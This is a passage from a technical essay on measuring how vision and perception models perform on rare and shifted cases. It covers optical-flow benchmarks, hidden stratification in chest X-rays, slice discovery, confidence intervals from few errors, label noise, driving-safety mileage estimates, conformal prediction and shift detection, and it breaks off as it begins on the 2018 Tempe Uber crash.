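For the first three groups, annotators marked five points per pair by hand. When five other people marked 100 of the same points, their marks were 0.58 pixels from the originals on average, well inside the 3-pixel tolerance of KITTI's measure, which FlowFactor also uses. Because five points is very few for a whole image, Reijalt and colleagues checked whether it was enough for ranking models. They ranked the models twice on 60 frame pairs from another dataset, using different points each time, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.95.

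They tested about 40 models trained only on FlyingChairs and then FlyingThings3D, so that none had trained on real video. They also used two larger real datasets that don't isolate causes. Slow Flow has 3,447 pairs with motion measured by high-speed cameras, and TAP-Flow has 3,757 pairs from ordinary videos with hand-tracked points. The table gives the percentage of points each model got wrong.

| Model | KITTI | Lighting | Large displacement | Occlusion | Repetitive texture | Slow Flow | TAP-Flow |
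|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 17.0 | 6.9 | 28.2 | 23.9 | 7.1 | 29.4 | 33.4 |
| SEA-RAFT (large) | 12.4 | 15.5 | 29.6 | 20.9 | 16.9 | 36.2 | 46.1 |
| DPFlow | 11.1 | 7.8 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 6.4 | 29.1 | 31.4 |
| WAFT | 10.1 | 1.0 | 29.7 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 28.1 | 37.8 |
| FlowFormer++ | 15.0 | 12.5 | 4.7 | 18.7 | 4.1 | 28.3 | 35.1 |
| GMFlowNet | 15.0 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 22.1 | 3.8 | 28.4 | 35.4 |

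Overall, models with lower error on KITTI, Sintel and Spring (a newer animated benchmark) tended to have lower error on real video. But among the models that beat RAFT on those benchmarks, accuracy on real video stalled or fell. WAFT's error is 7 points lower than RAFT's on KITTI, but only 1 point lower on Slow Flow and 4 points higher on TAP-Flow. No model in the comparison beat RAFT, which dates from 2020, by more than 3 points on either of the two larger real datasets.

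Training on more synthetic data did not reliably help. The most accurate models on FlowFactor were trained on the two standard sets, either alone or with a small amount of more realistic data.

Of the four difficulties, lighting and large displacement best predicted performance on Slow Flow, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.74. Models that did well on one difficulty also tended to do well on the others. Among the leading models, though, those that were stronger on large displacement and repetitive texture tended to be weaker on lighting and occlusion, with WAFT and FlowFormer++ as the extreme cases. Reijalt and colleagues suggest that models tuned for large motion do worse on scenes where little moves.

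This is a correlation across models that differ in many ways, so it doesn't show that improving one network on large motion would make it worse on still scenes. Selecting only leading models could also produce the pattern by itself. Reijalt and colleagues kept the models that ranked in the top ten for at least one difficulty (a figure caption gives the cut-off as fifteen). Suppose half of all models were good at large motion and, independently, half were good at lighting. The two skills would be uncorrelated across all models, but among those good at one or both, the correlation would be −0.5.

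Because of how the lighting and displacement groups are defined, a general bias towards predicting small or large motions would also help in one group and hurt in the other. For example, a program that always answered "no motion" would make no errors in the lighting group and get every point wrong in the displacement group. GMFlowNet does fairly well in both, so the trade-off isn't absolute. A better test would train one design several times with different shares of large motion in the training data and score each version on all four groups.

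### Strata that nobody labelled

Testers can report performance only on strata that someone has defined. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied what happens when an important stratum is left undefined. Their main example is a network that detects collapsed lungs in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air. The drain is visible on the X-ray, but the dataset's labels did not record it.

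A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain, and then labelled which test images showed a drain. The accuracy measure is AUROC, the probability that the network ranks a random positive image above a random negative one.

| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 |

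The network had apparently learned to look partly for the drain. A patient with a drain is already receiving treatment, while an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. Its alarms were also less reliable for these patients, with 60% correct on images without drains compared with 90% on images with drains.

When the negative images are the same, AUROC values recombine just as error rates do. If only 10% of the collapsed lungs arriving at an emergency department had drains, the expected value would be 0.1 × 0.94 + 0.9 × 0.77 = 0.79. (The test set's own mix gives 0.91, not 0.87, so the published values may not all come from exactly the same images.)

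Reviewers found the drains by looking through mistakes, but that method depends on the reviewer spotting a pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried labelling every subtype they could think of in advance, which misses any subtype not on their list. On a set of hip X-rays, a network that found 98.1% of fractures overall found only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. The subtle group had 38 cases, so the 90.0% figure is based on about four missed fractures.

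Their third method automatically grouped the test images by the network's internal features and compared groups with high and low error. For collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, so a person inspecting the two groups would probably have noticed the difference. The same method failed on a collection of bone and joint X-rays. It did not separate images of worn joints from the rest, although the network did badly on them (0.76, compared with 0.91 overall).

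*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason such grouping can fail. Training pushes a network to ignore differences that seem irrelevant to the answer, such as how a scanner processed the image. If one of those differences causes errors, the network's features may no longer contain it. Recorded patient data don't solve this either, because the recorded categories often don't match the cases where a model fails (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026).

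### Automatic slice discovery

Slice discovery methods automatically search for strata, also called "slices", where the model performs poorly. They represent each test image as a list of numbers, then cluster images that are similar and have similar errors. A person then looks at a high-error cluster and describes what its images share.

*Domino* (2022) clusters images using features from a model trained on images and text. These features may retain distinctions that the tested network has discarded. To evaluate the method, the researchers make a model fail on images with a chosen attribute, then check how many of the ten images ranked highest for a cluster have that attribute. This shows whether a method can recover a known weakness, but real weaknesses may be less clearly defined.

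Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether the results hold for an ordinary model. They trained an image network on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and showed 15 computer science students 20 images from each of several clusters. For each cluster, the students described a group of images they thought the model did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza. Johnson and colleagues then collected new images that fit each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the whole class.

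| What the students saw | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Clusters from Domino | 73% |
| Clusters from PlaneSpot, another method | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino was clearly better than looking at random errors. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of a cluster's 20 images were correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all clusters from the two methods. Because the methods look for errors, a cluster can consist of the few failures within a group that the model mostly handles well. All three students shown the same cluster gave the same description in only a quarter of cases.

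The study probably provides the least evidence about rare cases. Johnson and colleagues left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they could not find 15 matching images for each, and those descriptions likely cover the rarest groups.

A cluster is therefore better treated as a suggestion than as a finding. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) uses slice discovery to suggest weaknesses and a different tool to find all the images that fit a description. A team should test the description on images that weren't used to suggest it, for the same reason that it should choose ordinary strata before testing.

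### Accuracy on the line

Separate tests for hard cases would be less necessary if a model's score on an ordinary test predicted its score after a shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that it often does. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted each one's accuracy on a standard test against its accuracy on a shifted one. On many pairs of tests, the points fell close to a straight line:

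Φ⁻¹(accuracy after shift) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(standard accuracy)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where plain percentages would bunch together. If a were −0.5 and b were 1, models with standard accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% would score about 78%, 87% and 97% after the shift, all lower than before but in the same order.

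The fit was very close for new versions of standard image collections, with an R² of 0.996 for ImageNet and 0.997 for CIFAR-10, where 1 would put every model exactly on the line. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line, not off it. On satellite images from later years, the R² was 0.984 even though the shifted score was accuracy in the region of the world where the model did worst, so the pattern can also hold for accuracy on the worst-performing group.

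Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On the tumour slides from Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The spread remained after averaging ten training runs per model, though altering the training images reduced it. Adding random noise to photographs also broke the pattern. For wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed one line, with an R² of 0.88, and networks trained from scratch followed another more loosely, with an R² of 0.54.

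Two experiments described in earlier sections are also exceptions. CLIP's accuracy on sketches was far above the line for ImageNet-trained networks. On Waterbirds, group DRO and unweighted training had almost the same average accuracy but differed by 17 points on the worst group. CLIP learned from different kinds of data, and group DRO changed how training treats the groups. Teams working on hard cases usually make one of these changes, whereas the line works best for comparing models trained on the same data in the usual way.

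FlowFactor reports a different kind of exception, in which the trend held across the full range from weak to strong models but disappeared among those better than RAFT. All the models had the same training sets. A close fit over a wide range therefore isn't enough to choose between two strong models. Fitting the line also requires a team to label shifted examples and test several models on them, which already measures performance on the hard cases directly.

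### Average, class-averaged and worst-group error

Developers often want one number for choosing between models. In an invented example, 90% of the objects are vehicles, 9% are pedestrians and 1% are strollers. Class-averaged error is the mean of the three classes' error rates, so it counts each class equally, however rare it is.

| Model | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Strollers | Average error | Class-averaged error | Worst-group error |
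|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% | 60% | 3.3% | 24% | 60% |
| B | 3% | 20% | 40% | 4.9% | 21% | 40% |
| C | 3% | 6% | 45% | 3.7% | 18% | 45% |

Each measure gives a different winner. A does best on average error, but that measure barely reflects performance on strollers. If A missed every stroller, its average error would rise by only 0.4 points. Average error is still the right measure for the total number of mistakes, provided each kind of case is as common in the test set as in deployment and all mistakes are equally serious.

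Class-averaged error favours C, but the average hides differences within a class, such as those between collapsed lungs with and without drains, or between saloon cars and oversized trucks labelled "vehicle". A few examples can also change the average a lot. In a test set of 1,000 objects with 10 strollers, one more missed stroller raises it by 3.3 points, while one more missed vehicle raises it by 0.04.

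Worst-group error favours B, which misses twice as many pedestrians as A and more than three times as many as C. The measure counts only the worst group, and it depends on how the tester drew the groups. If blur or distance makes one group's errors unavoidable, the score will stop improving even if other groups improve. It also tends to overstate the worst group's true error when groups are small, because a group often ranks worst partly by chance. In the earlier example of 20 strata with 50 scenes each and a true error of 10% in every stratum, the worst stratum would typically show an error of about 18%.

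## How much can be claimed from few labelled hard cases?

Measuring the error rate on another 50 fast scenes would give a different result from the first 50. Binomial confidence limits turn the number of errors into a range for the true error rate. They assume that the scenes are independent random draws from the stratum and that every label is right.

### Limits from a count of errors

In the running example, the original model errs on 15 of 50 fast scenes, which gives an exact 95% interval of 17.9% to 44.6% for its true error rate on such scenes. If the true rate were 17.9%, a sample of 50 would contain 15 or more errors only 2.5% of the time. If it were 44.6%, a sample of 50 would contain 15 or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of tests.

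If deployment is 60% slow scenes with a 2% error rate and 40% fast scenes with an error rate between 17.9% and 44.6%, overall error could be between 8.4% (0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 17.9%) and 19.0% (0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 44.6%). The slow scenes add little uncertainty, because 19 errors in 950 scenes put their error rate between 1.2% and 3.1%. With 150 errors in 500 fast scenes, the interval for their error rate would narrow to about 26% to 34%.

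The retrained model errs on 6 of 50 fast scenes (12%), with an interval of 4.5% to 24.3%. This overlaps the original model's interval, but the test may still show that the retrained model is better if both models processed the same scenes. Suppose the retrained model corrects 12 of the original 15 errors and makes 3 new ones. The models then differ on 15 scenes, and the retrained model is correct on 12 of them. If neither model were better, a split at least this uneven would occur only 3.5% of the time.

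A common shortcut assumes that the estimated error rate p follows a bell curve and computes a 95% confidence interval as p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), where n is the number of scenes. With no errors in 50 scenes, p is 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 50 scenes can't show that the true error rate is exactly zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on testing language models, advises against the shortcut for fewer than a few hundred examples.

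The exact calculation is simple when there are no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of no errors in n independent scenes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

With 50 error-free scenes, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 5.8%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 error-free scenes.

Even a system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the target, would pass such a test, with no errors in 3,000 scenes, only 22% of the time. Allowing one error raises the requirement to about 4,700 scenes, and allowing two raises it to about 6,300. The team has to decide how many errors to allow before testing, because extending the test after each error gives the system extra chances to pass.

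### Frames from the same video

Fifty fast scenes seldom come from 50 separate drives. If a detector misses a cyclist in one frame, it will probably miss the same cyclist in the next, so the second frame adds little evidence. For n frames from videos of m frames each,

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between errors on two frames of the same video. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* uses the same denominator, called the design effect, for patients who share a clinic. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the formula for repeated attempts by one model. The variance of a count of errors includes a term for each attempt and a covariance for each pair of attempts, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of attempts.

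Suppose a team has 3,000 error-free frames, 100 from each of 30 videos, and ρ is 0.5. The effective number of cases is 3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 59, so the upper limit on the error rate is about 4.9% instead of 0.1%. Labelling more frames from the same videos could never raise the effective number above 60. (Using it in the binomial formula is a rule of thumb, but it gives the right scale.)

The 15 errors in 50 fast scenes might also be less informative than they look. If the scenes came from 10 videos of five frames each, and the model got every frame wrong in three videos and every frame right in the other seven, the team would effectively have 3 errors in 10 cases. The exact interval for fast scenes would then run from 6.7% to 65.2%, and deployment error could be from 3.9% to 27.3%.

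How strongly errors are correlated across frames depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for driving perception, compares two causes of errors in locating cars. Errors caused by rain can be treated as independent from one frame to the next, while those caused by an oncoming car's reflective surface recur in every frame that shows the car.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, assume that frames are highly correlated if the car has moved less than a metre between them, and hardly correlated after 10 metres. They acknowledge that this assumption is ad hoc. It seems reasonable for parked cars and signs, but a reflective lorry in the same lane can stay in view for kilometres.

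A team can avoid choosing ρ by estimating the uncertainty from the videos themselves. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the clustered standard error,

SE² = plain SE² + (1 / n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄) × (s_j − s̄)

where s_i is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, s̄ is the average, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different frames from the same video. In the example with 10 videos, the plain standard error is 6.5 points and the clustered one is 14.5 points, exactly what 10 independent cases would give.

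Another way to compute an interval is to resample whole videos. *CapMem* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, draws 10,000 random sets of videos with replacement, keeps all of a video's questions together, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) also resamples by video, and uses the same draws for every detector so that comparisons stay paired. These intervals leave out other sources of variation, such as retraining the model.

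Neither method helps when there are no errors, because every resampled set would also contain none and the interval would again run from 0% to 0%. Counting each video as one case gives a cautious upper limit on the error rate, which is 9.5% for 30 error-free videos. This limit still assumes that the videos are independent, but several may come from the same drive or city.

### Wrong labels in the test set

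A wrong label makes a correct prediction look like an error. If 1% of labels are wrong, a perfect model tested on 3,000 scenes will appear to make about 30 errors, so a score calculated from those labels could not show that a model's error rate is below 0.1%.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimate that on average at least 3.3% of test labels are wrong across ten widely used datasets. They used an algorithm to flag labels that conflicted with a network's predictions, then showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. The algorithm flagged 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and the workers rejected the original label for 2,916 of those, or 5.8% of the whole set.

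That figure leaves out errors the algorithm missed. Experts reviewed a random sample of unflagged images and found a problem with 16% of them, which raises the estimate for ImageNet to around 20%. Most of the additional cases were less serious than a plain mistake. In 9.1% of the unflagged images, both the given label and another label applied, while 3.2% clearly should have had a different label.

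Correcting the labels nearly reversed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the 1,428 images with a clear correction, though it hardly changed their ranking on the full test set. On those 1,428 images, NASNet fell from first with the original labels to 29th with the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned to reproduce the annotators' systematic mistakes. The selection method may exaggerate the reversal, though, because it used ResNet-50's predictions to flag images and propose corrections. This favours ResNet-50 and probably its smaller relative ResNet-18.

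In perception datasets, label errors are concentrated in the hard cases. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* found that most of the objects missing from the original labels of four datasets were small, hidden or in crowds. Re-annotating COCO added 16,219 objects, but only 2,685 were at least 40 pixels tall and clear enough for at least 80% of annotators to agree. A label error rate averaged over the whole test set will therefore understate the rate for distant or crowded objects.

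New labels can change scores substantially. RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI's labels, scores 78.5 in average precision with the original KITTI labels and 27.3 with the new ones. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, rises from 29.2 to 39.4 and becomes the best of the six detectors tested. The scores change partly because the new labels cover image regions that were marked to be ignored in KITTI's tests. Rankings on the other datasets changed much less.

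A team can recheck every apparent error by hand, which is quick if there are only 30. But that won't reveal cases where the model and the annotator made the same mistake, such as overlooking a half-hidden pedestrian. To find those, the team has to recheck a random sample of the apparent successes too. By the arithmetic above, ruling out shared mistakes at a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 careful rechecks.

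### Strata chosen after the results

The limits are also too narrow if a team calculates them for many strata and reports the most striking one. In the previous section's example of 20 strata with 50 scenes each and a true error rate of 10%, the probability that at least one stratum will have no errors is 10%. The usual upper limit for that stratum would be 5.8%, well below its true rate.

If the 20 strata were fixed in advance, the team can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% risk equally among them, giving each 0.25%. The upper limit for 50 error-free scenes then rises from 5.8% to 11.3%, and showing an error rate below 0.1% requires about 6,000 error-free scenes instead of 3,000. This correction doesn't work if someone drew the boundaries after looking at the errors, because nobody knows how many other boundaries they would have considered. The team then needs newly labelled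 scenes from the chosen stratum.

### How many miles show that a car is safe?

Because road deaths are rare, the same calculation gives very long distances. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting p to this rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

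A test without any deaths is the cheapest case, and Kalra and Paddock also asked harder questions. The table uses 95% confidence throughout.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no events in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
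| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In the last row, a fleet that is really 20% safer has an 80% chance of passing. Detecting a 5% reduction in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. As the cars become safer, their death rate becomes harder to measure precisely because there are fewer deaths to count.

These figures are based on the assumptions that the human death rate is known exactly, although it changes from year to year, and that the cars stay the same. A developer that updates its software every month can't add up the miles from all versions without arguing that the updates didn't make the cars less safe. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish safety before cars go on sale. Crashes and injuries are common enough to measure much sooner, as the next section's robotaxi figures show.

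Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many labelled images it would take to show that a perception system is safe enough. They estimate that people in Germany drove at least 250 million kilometres in 2019 for each death caused by a driver. Their cheapest case uses one frame every 10 metres, or 25 billion frames. They multiply this by 3 for statistical evidence, by 10 because people expect machines to be safer than human drivers, and by 2 because perception is only one cause of accidents. Labelling the resulting 1.5 trillion frames at about 0.78 euros each would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's annual economic output. The factors of 10 and 2 are judgements, but without them labelling would still cost about 58 billion euros.

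Engineers often hope to avoid such tests by using two separate systems, so that an accident requires both to fail. If the systems failed independently, showing a joint failure rate of one in a million would take only about 3,700 error-free cases for each system, because each would need a failure rate of one in a thousand. But Gottschalk and colleagues found that the errors of separately trained networks had a correlation close to 0.60, even when the networks differed in architecture and training data.

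With two systems that each fail 1% of the time, independence would give a joint failure rate of 0.01%. A correlation of 0.60 gives

0.01² + 0.60 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.6%

which is 60 times higher. Their experiments used small images of characters and objects, so the correlation for road scenes could be quite different. Using different sensors reduced it, but not by enough to provide the full saving. A team would have to measure the correlation, and for rare failures that again takes many labelled cases.

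### Allocating labels among strata

If a team knows the deployment mix and can sort scenes into strata before labelling them, it can choose how many labels each stratum gets. The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the best allocation for estimating an overall average in 1934:

labels for stratum s ∝ q_s × √(e_s × (1 − e_s))

where q_s is the stratum's share of deployment and e_s is its error rate. The square root is the standard deviation of a single result, which is 0.14 for a slow scene and 0.46 for a fast one. The table shows the typical random error in the deployment estimate with 1,000 labels.

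| Allocation | Slow scenes | Fast scenes | Typical random error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training mix | 950 | 50 | 2.6 |
| Deployment mix | 600 | 400 | 0.98 |
| Equal numbers | 500 | 500 | 0.90 |
| Neyman's formula | 314 | 686 | 0.85 |

Neyman's allocation would need only about 105 labels to match the training mix's precision. The gain over labelling equal numbers from each stratum is small, so a rough estimate of the error rates, such as one from a pilot of 50 scenes per stratum, is good enough. A team should still set a minimum number of labels for every stratum, because if the pilot found no errors in a stratum, its estimated error rate would be zero and the formula would assign it no labels.

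This allocation is best for estimating the overall deployment error, but labels on slow scenes don't support a claim about fast scenes alone.

### Testing on deliberately hard cases

In simulation or on a test track, a team can make dangerous situations much more common than they are on the road, then reweight the results to match road conditions. The weights are the importance weights described earlier, with the test distribution in place of the training distribution. Reweighting the training data was inefficient because rare cases had large weights. Here their weights are small because they are more common in the test than in deployment.

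Suppose another car cuts in sharply once in 10,000 encounters, and the system crashes in 1% of those cases and in no others, or once in a million encounters. Kalra and Paddock's formula requires 96 crashes to estimate the rate to within 20%, which means about 96 million ordinary encounters. If half of the test encounters are sharp cut-ins, the system crashes in 0.5% of tests, so the team gets 96 crashes from about 19,200 tests. The team then weights each crash by 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, which brings the estimate back to one in a million.

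In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. They left uneventful driving out of the training so that the algorithm could concentrate on critical moments. They report that this method made safety evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster without biasing the estimated crash rate. They also tested a real car on tracks, but the vehicles around it were simulated, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the car's cameras would have detected real ones.

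The method depends on knowing how common the dangerous situations are. If sharp cut-ins are twice as frequent as assumed, the true crash rate from cut-ins is twice the estimate. The method also depends on choosing the right situations. Suppose ordinary encounters cause another crash per million, perhaps because the perception system occasionally fails to detect a grey car against a grey wall. The 9,600 ordinary tests have only about a 1% chance of including such a crash, so the estimate will almost certainly be half the true rate. A team needs some evidence from ordinary driving to guard against this.

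### Correcting machine labels with human ones

Many teams have a large, slow model that can label recordings automatically. Its labels may be wrong, but a small human-labelled sample can measure by how much. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call their version of this idea *Prediction-powered inference*. For an error rate, the estimate is

average of machine judgements on all scenes + average of (human judgement − machine judgement) on the human-labelled scenes

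where each judgement is 1 if the tested model's answer looks wrong and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the tested model has an error rate of 24% on 20,000 fast scenes when measured against machine labels. Annotators check a separate random sample of 200 fast scenes and find 60 errors. Using machine labels on the same 200 scenes gives 48 errors, because they miss 16 real errors and add 4 false ones. The correction is (60 − 48) / 200 = 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 24% + 6% = 30%.

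The 200 human labels alone would also have given 30%, but with a typical random error of 3.2 points. The combined estimate has a typical random error of 2.2 points, about what 430 human labels alone would give. It is more precise because the two judgements agree on 90% of the scenes, so the difference between them varies less than the errors themselves.

This estimate is right on average even if the machine labels are inaccurate, provided the human-labelled scenes are a random sample from the same pool. If annotators skip the blurred scenes, the correction will miss the cases where the machine labels are worst. The gain in precision depends on how accurate the machine labels are. If the machine and human labels differed on 30% of scenes, the random error would be 3.8 points, which is larger than with human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, gives the machine labels less weight when they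 are poor.

Rare mistakes in the machine labels are a bigger problem. If the machine labels miss an error in 2% of scenes, a human sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of those scenes. The correction and its estimated uncertainty would then both be zero. The usual confidence intervals for this method rely on a normal approximation, so they are least reliable for small samples of rare cases.

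### Estimating error without labels

A team with no deployment labels can try to infer errors from the model's confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence. It takes three steps:

1. Measure the model's error on labelled held-out scenes from the training mix.
2. Find the confidence threshold at which the share of those scenes below it equals that error.
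3. Report the share of unlabelled deployment scenes below the threshold as the deployment error.

In the running example, 3.4% of held-out scenes should fall below the threshold. If these are 2% of slow scenes and 30% of fast ones, the method estimates a deployment error of 13.2%, which is correct. But suppose the model is overconfident on fast scenes, and only 15% of them fall below the threshold, along with 2.8% of slow ones. The held-out total is still 3.4%, so the threshold looks correct, but the deployment estimate is now 0.60 × 2.8% + 0.40 × 15% = 7.7%, when the true error is 13.2%. The held-out set couldn't reveal the problem because only 5% of its scenes were fast.

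Garg and colleagues report that their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, on tests that included altered images, new versions of standard datasets and some of the WILDS data. They also prove that, without assumptions about the shift, finding a model's accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible model.

Other methods compare the answers of several models. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found that when two networks are trained from different random starts, the share of inputs they disagree on is often about the same as the share each gets wrong. This can't hold in general. In a task with two possible answers, networks that each err on 30% of scenes would disagree on 42% if their errors were independent. If their errors had the correlation of 0.60 that Gottschalk and colleagues measured,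 they would disagree on 17%. They would disagree on 30%, matching the error rate, only if the correlation were about 0.29.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses the linear relationship between standard and shifted accuracy described in the previous section. When accuracies fall close to a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree tend to fall on nearly the same line. A team can fit the agreement line without deployment labels, then use it to estimate a model's deployment accuracy from its standard accuracy. The method relies on accuracy following a line under the deployment shift, which it did not do for tumour slides from a new hospital.

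Estimating deployment error without deployment labels always requires some assumption. Suppose 20% of deployment images contain a kind of dim shape that never occurs in training, and the model labels each one "pedestrian". The shapes could all be pedestrians or all be signposts. The training data, deployment images and model outputs would be identical in both cases, so any method that uses no deployment labels would give the same estimate. But the true error rates would differ by 20 percentage points, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 10 points in one case.

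Strict covariate shift with overlap rules out this example, because the training data would then show what the shapes are, and importance weights could correct the held-out error. But unlabelled images can't confirm that the assumption holds.

### Prediction sets under a shift

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers, such as "pedestrian or signpost", and controls how often the set includes the right one. It doesn't estimate the error rate. The team scores each labelled calibration scene, for example as 1 minus the model's probability for the right answer, and finds a threshold that about 90% of the scores fall below. For a new scene, the set includes every answer whose score is below the threshold. If calibration and deployment scenes come from the same distribution, the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is.

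*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends this guarantee by giving each calibration score its importance weight. The new scene also has a weight, but its score is unknown, so the method treats that score as larger than all the others.

With 950 slow and 50 fast calibration scenes, the weights add up to 1,000 and a new fast scene adds 8, or 0.8% of the total, which hardly affects the threshold. But if only 1 of the 1,000 calibration scenes is fast, a new fast scene has a weight of 400, which is 29% of the new total. The calibration scores then hold less than 90% of the weight, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. That output accurately reflects how little the team knows, but it can't be used to decide whether a car should brake.

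The guarantee requires overlap, the same right answers for the same inputs, and exact weights. It also holds only on average over deployment, so sets that contained the right answer for 98% of slow scenes and 78% of fast ones would meet the 90% target. A team can calibrate on fast scenes separately, but a finite threshold requires at least 9 calibration scenes for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage. A team with fifty fast scenes therefore can't produce useful 99% sets without further assumptions.

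### Whether a shift can be detected

A team might settle for an alarm that sounds when deployment starts to differ from training. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) points out that how well any alarm can work depends on how much the two distributions overlap. In the running example, even the best classifier from the earlier distance calculation is wrong about 32.5% of single scenes, but a batch of scenes is far easier to judge. Fifty scenes from the training mix contain 2.5 fast ones on average, and fifty from deployment contain 20. An alarm set to sound at eight or more fast scenes would sound falsely for 0.3% of training batches and miss about 0.01% of deployment batches. A common shift is therefore easy to detect if the monitoring software can recognise fast motion.

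Recent work suggests that changes in image style can be detected without labelled examples of them. Gabetni and colleagues report that anomaly detectors and other standard methods for finding unfamiliar inputs work badly on these shifts. Their method starts with known training images and an unlabelled mixture of ordinary and shifted images. It labels the images in the mixture that are closest to the training data as ordinary and the furthest as shifted, then spreads these labels to neighbouring images in a pretrained network's feature space. They report that it matches detectors trained with labelled examples of both kinds, and that it carries over to other types of shift. Their comparisons include artistic renditions, artificially corrupted photographs and AI-generated images.

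The method always starts by marking the furthest images as shifted, even if the mixture contains no shift. It therefore seems better suited to finding shifted images when a team already suspects a shift than to deciding whether one has happened.

Detecting a new rare case is much harder. If a new kind of vehicle appears in one scene in 1,000, a batch of 1,000 scenes may well contain none. If the batch contains one and the detector flags it along with 1% of ordinary scenes, the team also gets about ten false alarms. The vehicle barely changes the overall distribution, but an error on it could cause an accident.

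A model can be right on an unfamiliar input and wrong on a familiar one. Hodge and colleagues distinguish inputs outside the conditions a system was designed for, inputs inside them that the training data barely cover, and inputs that the model failed to learn although the data covered them. They see detection as a way to check during operation that the assumptions behind a safety case still hold. A detector that compares inputs with the training data could flag the first two kinds, but it would not be expected to flag the third, because those inputs resemble the training data. An alarm also doesn't measure how much the error rate has changed, so the team still has to label a fresh random sample from deployment.

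## What has happened when driverless cars met rare scenes?

A company that finds a safety defect in its driverless cars must report it to US regulators, and the reports often describe what the car detected as well as what it did. These details help separate failures of perception from failures of decision, which was not possible with the two benchmarks of rare driving scenes described earlier.

### The death in Tempe

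On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software, with a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

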